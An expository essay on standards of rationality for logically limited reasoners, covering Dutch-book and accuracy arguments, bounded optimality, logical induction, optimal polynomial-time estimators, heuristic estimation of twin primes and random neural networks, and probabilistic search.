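If we judge opinions by how close they come to the ideal, a lucky guess can count as better than Good's opinion. The Brier score, a common measure of distance, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth. Good's 10% for each digit scores 0.90, made up of 0.81 for the correct digit, 1, and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Someone who gave 90% to the digit 1 on a groundless hunch, and divided the rest equally, would score about 0.01, which is far closer to the ideal. A defender of this test can reply that the guesser had no basis for her opinion, but then an opinion is rational because of its basis, not its distance from the ideal.

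*Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* argues against the ideal of logical omniscience, even for agents who never make mistakes. Suppose such an agent works out a proof, and a trusted doctor then tells her that she has taken a drug that makes people bad at logic. The drug hasn't affected her, but all her evidence suggests that it has. Omniscience requires her to stay certain of the theorem, while proportioning her belief to her evidence requires her to doubt it. If she ignores the doctor, she is dogmatic. According to the paper, Smithies's answer to this argument would commit the agent to irrational opinions about herself.

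### Losses that Alice could see coming

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability treats Alice's probabilities as prices for bets, as logical induction does. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that someone who breaks these laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money in every possible world.

Alice's 10% fails this test. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 9 cents that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. The digit is a 1 in every logically possible world, so she loses her 9 cents in all of them, which makes this single bet a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that this makes the test implausibly strong, since the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not.

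Ian Hacking found a way to weaken the test in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). The standard axioms mention possibility:

- Pr(A) is never negative.
- Pr(A) = 1 if not-A is impossible.
- Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) if "A and B" is impossible.

Hacking kept these axioms but replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for Alice if she does not know that it is false. He used a strict sense of "know", in which Alice can know p, know that p implies q, and understand modus ponens, yet not know q because she has never put them together. Hacking assigned probabilities to sentences rather than propositions because logicians usually treat equivalent propositions as identical, so nobody could know one without knowing the other.

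In the older argument, the bookmaker knows no more than Alice about the world but can be a much better mathematician. Hacking also required him to know no more mathematics than she does. Such a bookmaker cannot exploit her 10%, because neither of them knows the digit. He could exploit her if she gave each digit 11%, because she would then pay up to $1.10 for all ten tickets, although she knows that exactly one of them will pay a dollar.

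Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, objected that Hacking's rule is too weak. If Alice has not noticed that her probabilities are incoherent, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does cannot have noticed either, so she counts as rational as long as she does not know that she is incoherent. The rule would let her pay 60 cents for a ticket on "the digit is a 7" and 60 cents for one on "the digit is not a 7" if it had never occurred to her that only one of them can pay, so the less she thinks about logic, the easier the rule is to satisfy.

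Eells thought that a rational person must recognise simple logical facts but may miss complex ones, or perhaps that rationality comes in degrees according to how much she recognises. He criticised Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal for using a standard other than complexity. Garber required omniscience about truth-functional logic only, so his agents must recognise enormously long tautologies but may doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F".

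Eells did not supply a measure of complexity, and Alice's case shows why one is hard to find. Calculating the millionth decimal takes many steps, so a measure that counts steps would excuse her for not knowing it, yet her laptop can do the calculation in a second. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Hacking and Eells with the idea behind logical induction, which limits the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can construct in polynomial time. Under this criterion, Alice's inattention no longer protects her, although the criterion does not constrain her belief about any single digit.

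### Accuracy and the duty to calculate

An argument from accuracy leads to a similar standard without relying on bets. James Joyce argued in 1998 that probabilities are irrational if some alternative set would be more accurate in every possible world. Pettigrew keeps the argument but, like Hacking, counts only the worlds that a person has not ruled out by observation, calculation or any other kind of thinking. He does so because he takes rationality to mean doing the best one can from one's own limited perspective. If an alternative is more accurate in every world Alice considers open, it is better from her perspective, so she has no excuse for rejecting it.

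Pettigrew relies on a 2009 theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues that generalises one of de Finetti's. Under this theorem, probabilities escape this criticism exactly when they are a weighted average of the open worlds, where each world is a list of ones for true sentences and zeros for false ones. The laws that Alice must obey therefore depend on what she has noticed. Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B".

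| What Alice has noticed | Open worlds | What her probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Each lies between 0 and 1 |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | Pr(C) is at least Pr(A) and at least Pr(B), and at most their sum |
| A and B cannot both be true | 3 | Pr(C) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) |

Suppose she gives all three sentences 10%. Once she has noticed both facts, she would do better to give A and B 6.7% each and C 13.3%. This lowers her Brier score by 0.0033 in each of the three remaining worlds. Before she noticed either fact, she also had to allow for a world where A is true and C is false. The change would raise her score in that world from 0.83 to 0.89, so it was not guaranteed to help.

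Pettigrew also asks how the reasoner should change her probabilities when a calculation rules out worlds. If she already has a probability for the sentence she learns, she should use ordinary conditional probability, but often she has none. Suppose she gives A a probability of 1/4, B 2/3 and "A or B" 3/4, has no opinion about "A and B", and is about to find out from a truth table whether A and B are both true. Pettigrew shows that some set of weights on the open worlds must reproduce her present probabilities, and that she must plan to drop the worlds she rules out and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. In this example the weights are 2/12 for both, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If the table shows that A and B are not both true, her probabilities become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. Any other plan would expose her to a sure loss, and some alternative to her present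 and planned probabilities would be more accurate in every open world.

Alice has broken no rule described so far by leaving her laptop closed. To address what he calls logical sloth, Pettigrew uses the rule familiar from metareasoning, that she should calculate whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. He bases it on a theorem that Good published in 1967. Suppose someone offers her a ticket on 7 for 20 cents. At 10% she would refuse it and gain nothing. If she calculated the digit first, she would have a 10% chance of finding a 7 and making 80 cents, so the calculation is worth 8 cents. A second of computing costs far less. Her 10% is therefore a rational opinion, but she is irrational to bet without calculating. Good did nothing wrong by not calculating, because he could not have bought the answer for 8 cents.

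This explains ordinary judgments well. A logic teacher who doubts one of de Morgan's laws deserves criticism because she could check it with almost no effort, while a beginner with the same doubt may not deserve it. It also preserves part of Smithies's view. An agent for whom reasoning takes no time or effort must be logically omniscient, but she may remain ignorant of the world because observation still takes time or effort.

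The difficulty is that Alice works out the value of a calculation from her own probabilities. Suppose she had given 90% to the digit 7 for no reason. All ten digits would still be open, so her opinion would pass the accuracy test. She would expect to gain 70 cents by buying the ticket without calculating and 72 cents (90% of 80 cents) by calculating first, so the calculation would be worth only 2 cents to her. Under the rule, if the calculation costs 5 cents, the careful reasoner should do it and the overconfident one need not. Eells's complaint that the agent sets her own standard applies here too.

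### The best program for the machine

Russell and Wefald doubted that axioms for opinions could be the right standard of rationality. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes their view that estimates made in limited time, which Good called "dynamic probabilities" in 1977, cannot obey the standard axioms. If they are right, it makes sense to judge the program that produces the estimates rather than the estimates themselves.

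Russell and Devika Subramanian did this in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program l that maximises

V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, E is the class of environments the agent will face, and V is the expected utility the agent obtains there. The comparison covers every program that M can run. It includes all the time a program takes, so a program that deliberates too long about what to compute simply scores worse.

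Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with calculative rationality, which requires only that a program eventually return the choice that was best when it started. A medical program could meet that standard even if it gave its advice after the patient had died. They believed, without proof, that such designs may be a poor starting point for building bounded-optimal agents. They constructed provably bounded-optimal agents for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. They also defined a weaker standard, which a program meets if, given a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match the best program on the original machine.

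Whether 10% is a good answer depends on the machine and the questions. If Alice's laptop is asked about random digits among the first million decimals, the best program calculates each digit when it has ten seconds per question and looks it up when it has only a thousandth of a second, since a million digits fit into less than half a megabyte. Answering 10% for every digit can be the best policy only if the machine is short of both time and memory.

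But if E contains a single question, about the millionth decimal, the best program just prints "1", and the lucky guesser meets the standard perfectly. Good also could not have used the standard as a guide in 1950, because which program is best is itself a mathematical fact that he had no way to know.

### Testing hypotheses that promise rewards

A more recent theory sets a standard that an agent can meet without finding the best program. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Before each one it estimates the reward it will get, then it chooses an option and receives a reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward for taking it. The agent has to meet two requirements:

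- In the long run, its average estimate must not exceed its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that on day n the agent can either take 30 cents or name the nth decimal of π and receive a dollar if it is right. An agent that assigns each digit a probability of 10% takes the 30 cents. One hypothesis recommends calculating the digit and naming it, and predicts a reward of a dollar. Every test of this hypothesis pays the full dollar, so the shortfall stays at zero and the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. The agent must therefore raise its estimate of its own reward to a dollar on all but finitely many days. Because it must also avoid overestimating,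 its average reward has to rise to a dollar too, which requires naming the right digit on almost every day.

Another hypothesis recommends naming 7 every time and also promises a dollar. That answer is correct in about one test in ten, so the hypothesis's shortfall grows by about 90 cents per test and the agent can keep rejecting it. The tests never end, but they can become so rare that their average cost approaches zero. If the questions concerned digits that no efficient program could predict, the agent could take the 30 cents.

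The agent judges a hypothesis by its record of predicting rewards and learns an option's reward by taking it, so each choice also tests a hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted a theory that still works when other players predict the agent. Suppose another player predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts a dollar in the other. An omniscient agent that deduced it would take the left box could also deduce that the dollar was in the right one, and should take that instead. An agent that judges options by their record does not need to make this deduction. The theory does not determine how a game must end, however, and they prove a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result that a wide range of outcomes can persist when players meet repeatedly.

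An agent that learns by testing has to try things, including dangerous ones. If a hypothesis predicts a large reward for drinking from an unlabelled bottle, the agent must at some point test it, and the theory's long-run guarantees are of little use to an agent that does not survive the test. Like logical induction, the theory also permits any behaviour for a finite number of days, so no single answer Alice gives about the millionth decimal can violate it.

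### What could decide between them

The clearest disagreement is about the reasoner who gives 90% to the digit 7 without a reason. Hacking and Pettigrew cannot fault her opinion itself, even if they can criticise other things she does. Yet if she paid 50 cents at each of the first 1,000 decimals of π for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 7, she would spend 500 dollars and get back 95. Such a record would be evidence against her way of forming opinions, just as poor results in coverage tests are evidence against a numerical method. Good's 10% also rests on a record, since nobody has proved that sevens make up a tenth of π's decimals in the long run. But a record is evidence about a method used many times, so it counts against a single opinion only if one can say which method produced that opinion.

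It would also help to prove that no program on Alice's machine could improve on 10% in the time available. Her ignorance would then be excusable regardless of her own view of the matter. Eells's distinction between simple and complex facts needs such results, as does any claim that a program is the best possible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that logical induction does not yet provide them, since it sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will take.

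There may be no general standard of rationality for limited reasoners. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing on his blog in 2026, would like a model of belief that doesn't assume that an agent can instantly access all her information, and ideally one that assumes little about how her mind works. He is not sure this is possible, because her limits may depend on low-level details that follow no simple pattern. Bounded optimality takes such details into account by defining rationality relative to a particular machine, so what is rational for one machine may not be rational for another.

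A standard of rationality for limited reasoners still needs a class of questions, and the arguments about losses, accuracy and programs do not supply one. The best program depends on the class. For the millionth decimal of π alone, it simply prints "1". For the first million decimals, it calculates them or uses a table. For digits beyond the reach of any computer, it may do no better than give each possible digit a probability of 10%. An engineer can take the class from the job the system has to do. A philosopher who wants to know whether Alice was rational on one afternoon has no such job to go by, and has to decide which other questions count as similar to hers.

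## Whether one method can serve proofs and numerical problems

Alice could write her integral as a sentence of arithmetic, such as "the integral of x² from 0 to 1 lies between 0.33 and 0.34", and look up its price in a logical inductor. She would get an estimate much sooner from ten evaluations of the integrand and a prior over functions. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their work similar in spirit to probabilistic numerics but wider in scope, because they want probabilities for every query in a formal language rather than answers to particular numerical questions.

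The argument for using one method for everything is that a reasoner seldom knows in advance which questions will matter, and different kinds of question depend on one another. For example, Alice might use an integral to estimate how many primes lie below some limit, but how far she can trust the estimate depends on the unproved Riemann hypothesis. If she uses one method for integrals and another for conjectures, she needs some way to include her doubt about the hypothesis in her uncertainty about the estimate.

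The argument for specialising is that accuracy comes from assumptions about a problem's structure. Assuming that x² was smooth reduced Alice's stated error from 0.029 to 0.0004, and no comparable assumption covers all the sentences of arithmetic. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) illustrates how large a general method can become. It treats logical sentences as points in a space with one dimension for each description of a possible world, up to a limit on how deeply "for every" and "there is" are nested. For a language with a single relation, "x knows y", one quantifier gives four descriptions, which specify whether anyone knows herself and whether anyone doesn't. With two nested quantifiers, Huang's formula gives 2^512 descriptions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With three, it gives 2 to a power that itself has about ten billion digits. Many of these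 descriptions are contradictory, but no algorithm can identify all the contradictory ones. By comparison, Alice's integral needed a ten-by-ten table of covariances.

### Limits from computational complexity

Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty has to draw on computational complexity theory. Mathematicians count 2^43112609 − 1 as a known prime, but they would not claim to know the next prime after it, even though it too is a single, definite number. Aaronson explains that a fast algorithm can print the digits of the first number, while no known algorithm provably finds the second quickly. On his account, what a person knows depends on which questions she can answer efficiently. Garrabrant and colleagues found his argument compelling and credit it as one inspiration for limiting their traders to polynomial time.

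A result from complexity theory, used in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017), shows how strong the constraint is. Suppose a seller uses a polynomial-time program to price tickets on SAT problems, where a ticket pays out if some choice of true and false for the variables makes a given propositional formula true. Unless P = NP, some buyer with a polynomial-time program, possibly slower than the seller's, can gain more than a fixed amount at infinitely many formula lengths. A logical inductor avoids being exploited by such buyers because it takes far longer to set its prices than they take to trade. So even for this one class of finite questions, a pricing method apparently can't be both fast and safe from every fast trader.

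A method can be the best available even if it is exploitable. This weaker aim has led to two attempts at a method that covers more than a single kind of integral but less than all of mathematics.

### The best estimate for a class of questions

As with bounded optimality, a method cannot be tested on a single question, because the best answer is the question's truth value. MacFie therefore evaluates a *plausibility function*, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every question in a class. MacFie considers only questions that an algorithm can settle, because a bet on a statement that nobody can prove or refute may never pay out.

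Judging a function by its worst case doesn't help, because answering 1/2 to every question is safest unless the function can solve the problem exactly. MacFie therefore prefers the average score over the questions that come up in practice. Better scores usually take more computation, and the simplest way to handle this is to set a limit on computation and look for the best function within it.

Kosoy had already worked out a detailed theory of this kind in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), which begins with a friend who sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. An estimate like Alice's for N gives it about a 22% chance of being prime, so betting on prime looks attractive, though the bet would have lost because the number is 271 × 28099. Kosoy doubts that statements such as "an odd perfect number exists" have meaningful probabilities, because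 a bet on one might never be settled, whereas a bet on the licence plate can be settled in a predictable time.

An estimation problem in Kosoy's theory consists of a function f, which gives the correct answer to each question x, and a probability distribution over questions for each size k. For yes-or-no questions f is 1 or 0, but it can also be a bounded numerical quantity. An estimator P is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

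E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where the average is over questions of size k and ε(k) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. (Other versions of the theory allow ε to shrink more slowly.)

A simpler restriction shows why this yields something like a probability. Suppose the questions are whether random numbers of up to 300 digits are prime, and the estimator may look only at the last digit. Nearly all primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, as do 40% of all numbers, so the rule with the smallest average squared error gives 0.36% for those endings and practically 0 for the rest. These are ordinary conditional probabilities. Kosoy's definition replaces "looks only at the last digit" with "runs in polynomial time". Primality is then no longer uncertain, because a polynomial-time test exists. But if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Kosoy can construct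 yes-or-no questions for which the constant answer 1/2 is optimal.

Optimal estimators behave much like probabilities in other ways:

- They are calibrated, provided that questions with similar estimates are not too rare.
- The estimates for two events that exclude each other add up.
- For events that are independent in a suitable computational sense, the estimates multiply.
- Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average.

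Whether an optimal estimator exists depends on the problem. Kosoy's estimator applies when a program can generate random questions together with their answers. For factoring, the program can do this by choosing two primes, multiplying them and using a digit of the smaller one as the answer. The estimator generates a large set of these solved examples, runs every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the program with the smallest squared error. The method is general but slow. With a limit of 20 bits, which very few useful programs meet, there are about two million programs to test on 20⁴ = 160,000 examples, so the estimator needs over 300 billion runs before it can answer a new question.

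Some problems have no optimal estimator. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator must match rival programs that get a fixed number of free bits for each question size. If there is only one question of each size, a rival could receive its answer as a single bit, so an optimal estimator would have to be almost perfectly accurate. When no efficient program can answer such questions, no efficient program is an optimal estimator for them. This result proves that the difficulty with Alice's opinion about a single digit of π also arises here.

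Kosoy's definition therefore covers both decidable mathematical questions and numerical problems, but it doesn't provide a single reasoner for them. Each class of questions needs its own estimator, and one that works well for factoring need not work for integrals. The estimator gives only an expected value, so a user who wanted a standard deviation for a numerical answer would also have to estimate the square of the answer.

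The choice of class also leaves room for disagreement. MacFie discusses Gödel's claim about π that for every n there is a digit other than 0 between the nth and the n²th. Gödel thought its probability approaches 1 as people check larger n, and the logician George Boolos wondered for which n it would pass 0.999. If the claim is decidable, someone could build its truth value into a plausibility function of any class. MacFie concludes that it makes more sense to assess general methods than individual values.

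The mathematician Doron Zeilberger predicted that papers would one day announce Goldbach's conjecture as true "with probability larger than 0.99999", but two readers who choose different classes may not accept the same figure. MacFie adds that doubts accumulate when results build on one another, as they did across Alice's 10,000 numbers.

### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity without solved examples, by reasoning about its definition. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, hope to turn this practice into an algorithm. Their *heuristic estimator* would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess based on those arguments. A proof checker is similar, but it gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof.

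The main rule is to treat two facts as independent until an argument shows how they are related. The leading example concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number n near x is prime with probability 1/ln x, and so is n + 2. If these two facts are independent, both numbers are prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for all x below a billion gives about 2.59 million pairs.

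A reasoner can then correct the estimate with an argument that relates x to x + 2. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Division by 3 lowers the chance. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2, and if the remainder is 1, 3 divides x + 2. The chance that 3 does not divide x + 2 is therefore 1/2 instead of 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factors for 5 and 7 are 15/16 and 35/36. These four corrections together raise the estimate by 37%, and the corrections for all primes together raise it by 32%, to 3,425,308. The actual number of pairs is 3,424,506.

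The same rule can fail completely. The presumption gives nearly the same initial estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 1, and implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many. In fact one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano, Neyman and Xu also give an example from logic circuits. A circuit with three random input bits outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Each of these is 1 with probability 3/8, so if they were independent, the output would be 1 with probability

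(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or 47%.

But the two values share an input and usually agree, and the true probability is 25%.

These failures show that the estimate for twin primes needs a wider margin of error. If each pair is treated as a separate chance event, the count should typically differ from the estimate by about 1,850, and the actual difference of 802 fits well. But that margin does not allow for an overlooked relation between x and x + 2, and an overlooked relation caused all of the error for neighbouring primes. Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities measure only the uncertainty from chance.

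They list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt for circuits sometimes produces probabilities below 0 or above 1. A dishonest adviser can also make an estimate worse by choosing which valid proofs to present. Suppose a sum has three terms, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. An adviser who proves only that the first is 1 will move the estimate from 0 to 1, even if the other two are both −1 and the true sum is −1.

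A logical inductor would learn to rely on arguments like the one about twin primes only after many of them had succeeded. This suggests using an estimator to work out what follows from the known relations and an inductive method to learn how often such estimates hold up. The combination would supply what is missing from the margin for twin primes, but nobody has yet built the estimator.

### Errors that an estimator could predict

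Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose the further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They consider the sum of the sixth decimals of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. After calculating that the first digit is 5, the guess becomes 90.5, and after all twenty it is 78, the true sum. Before any calculation, the estimator's guess about its own later guess should also be 90.

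This resembles the consistency that Icard requires of a reasoner choosing what to compute, but it is hard to use as a test because an estimator could recognise questions about its own future guesses and handle them as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more objective version, in which errors must average to zero over a distribution of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They prove that, for one class of problems about products of correlated normal variables, finding such an estimator with a simple linear form is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT problem.

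Their other case was the permanent of a matrix. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products over all such choices. If every entry is positive, the permanent must be positive, but the estimator that met the statistical conditions sometimes gave negative values for such matrices. They concluded that the objective approach is unlikely to succeed.

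That verdict seems too harsh on average accuracy in general, since their estimator could only combine three predictors. Kosoy's standard compares an estimator with every efficient program, including one that replaces these negative values with 0, which would always be closer to the truth. But the standard ignores sufficiently rare errors, so an optimal estimator could still give absurd answers on unusual matrices. Someone who cares about one particular matrix needs an estimate that is consistent with what can be proved about it.

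### Estimates for random neural networks

The clearest success so far is on a numerical problem. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied neural networks with randomly chosen weights. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with 0. The task is to find the network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results.

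A unit's average output can be calculated without sampling. If its weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative sums with 0, a standard formula gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network, the sums in the next layer are again close to normal, so an algorithm can carry means and covariances forward from layer to layer. For more accuracy, Wu and colleagues also track higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one.

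In networks with 256 units per layer, the method's best versions were about 1,000 times as accurate as sampling, measured by squared error, when there were two hidden layers and both used the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers the advantage was a factor of 10 to 100, and with eight the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method is particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error below 30%. For probabilities that small, sampling does worse than always answering zero.

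These comparisons count operations, not time, and the current programs spend most of their running time on steps that account for few of the operations. The guarantees also apply only to untrained networks. Training selects weights that work together, so a method that treats them as unrelated may go wrong, as it did for neighbouring primes. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the process was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

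They nevertheless conjecture that this style of reasoning can match any estimation procedure, provided it has access to the process that selected the parameters. If so, it could estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing a game. Their own results are much narrower. The approach began as a general theory of mathematical guesswork, but they designed the algorithm by hand for one family of networks, and it beat sampling by exploiting that family's structure. It also returns a single estimate, without estimating the error for the particular network.

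### Searching among discrete possibilities

Probabilistic numerics has moved in the opposite direction, from integrals towards problems closer to proof search. In 2021 Julia Grosse, Cheng Zhang and Philipp Hennig applied it to searches in which different sequences of choices can lead to the same position, as in noughts and crosses. They placed a joint Gaussian distribution over the values of the explored positions and used a simplified model for the rest, so that results from one path also informed estimates for others. Their method compared favourably with non-probabilistic methods at noughts and crosses and at selecting variables for a statistical model.

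Grosse and other colleagues later turned to language models, which generate text one token at a time. The most probable text is hard to find because a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4. Ten equally likely tokens can follow A, so each pair that begins with A has a probability of 0.06. After B, one token has a probability of 0.9, so that pair has a probability of 0.36. A program that always picks the most likely next token would start with A and miss this pair. The standard remedy, beam search, keeps a fixed number of the most probable beginnings at each length, whether or not they still look worth pursuing.

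A program with a prior can do better. If the most probable next token typically has a probability of about 0.5, the program estimates that the best pair has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.2 after B, so it examines A first. The best pair there has a probability of only 0.06, so it examines B next. If it had found 0.54 after A, it could have stopped, because no pair that starts with B can exceed 0.4. Grosse and colleagues reported that a search guided by such estimates found texts at least as probable as those from beam search while examining fewer beginnings.

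This brings two of the research programmes close together, because the same distribution describes the program's uncertainty about the answer and determines where it looks next. The search also depends on what the program has already found, unlike the fixed plan for Alice's integral. A full account of metareasoning would also need to include how much a slightly more probable text is worth and how much computation each step uses. Another difficulty with proofs is that an unfinished one may give no sign of whether it will succeed, whereas a partial text already has a probability that limits how good the whole can be.

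### How a general method could prove itself

A fair comparison would give a general method and a specialised one the same machine and the same amount of time, on problems that the designers of the general method had not seen. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues planned something similar, a private set of examples for testing proposed estimators, because anyone can write an algorithm that contains the right answers to a known list. The general method's time would have to include the search for useful arguments, such as discovering that remainders matter for twin primes, or finding something as good as cumulants for random networks.

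The scores should cover stated uncertainty as well as accuracy, and the most informative problems would mix the two kinds of doubt. The estimate of 3,425,308 twin primes depends on a sum that a computer could approximate by an integral, and on the unproved assumption that no further relation between x and x + 2 matters. A specialist in numerical integration can estimate the error from the integral but not from the assumption. A general method that gave calibrated ranges for many such counts, including some where the presumption of independence fails, would do something neither kind of specialist can do alone. On a plain integral like Alice's, it would probably still do worse than the trapezoidal rule.
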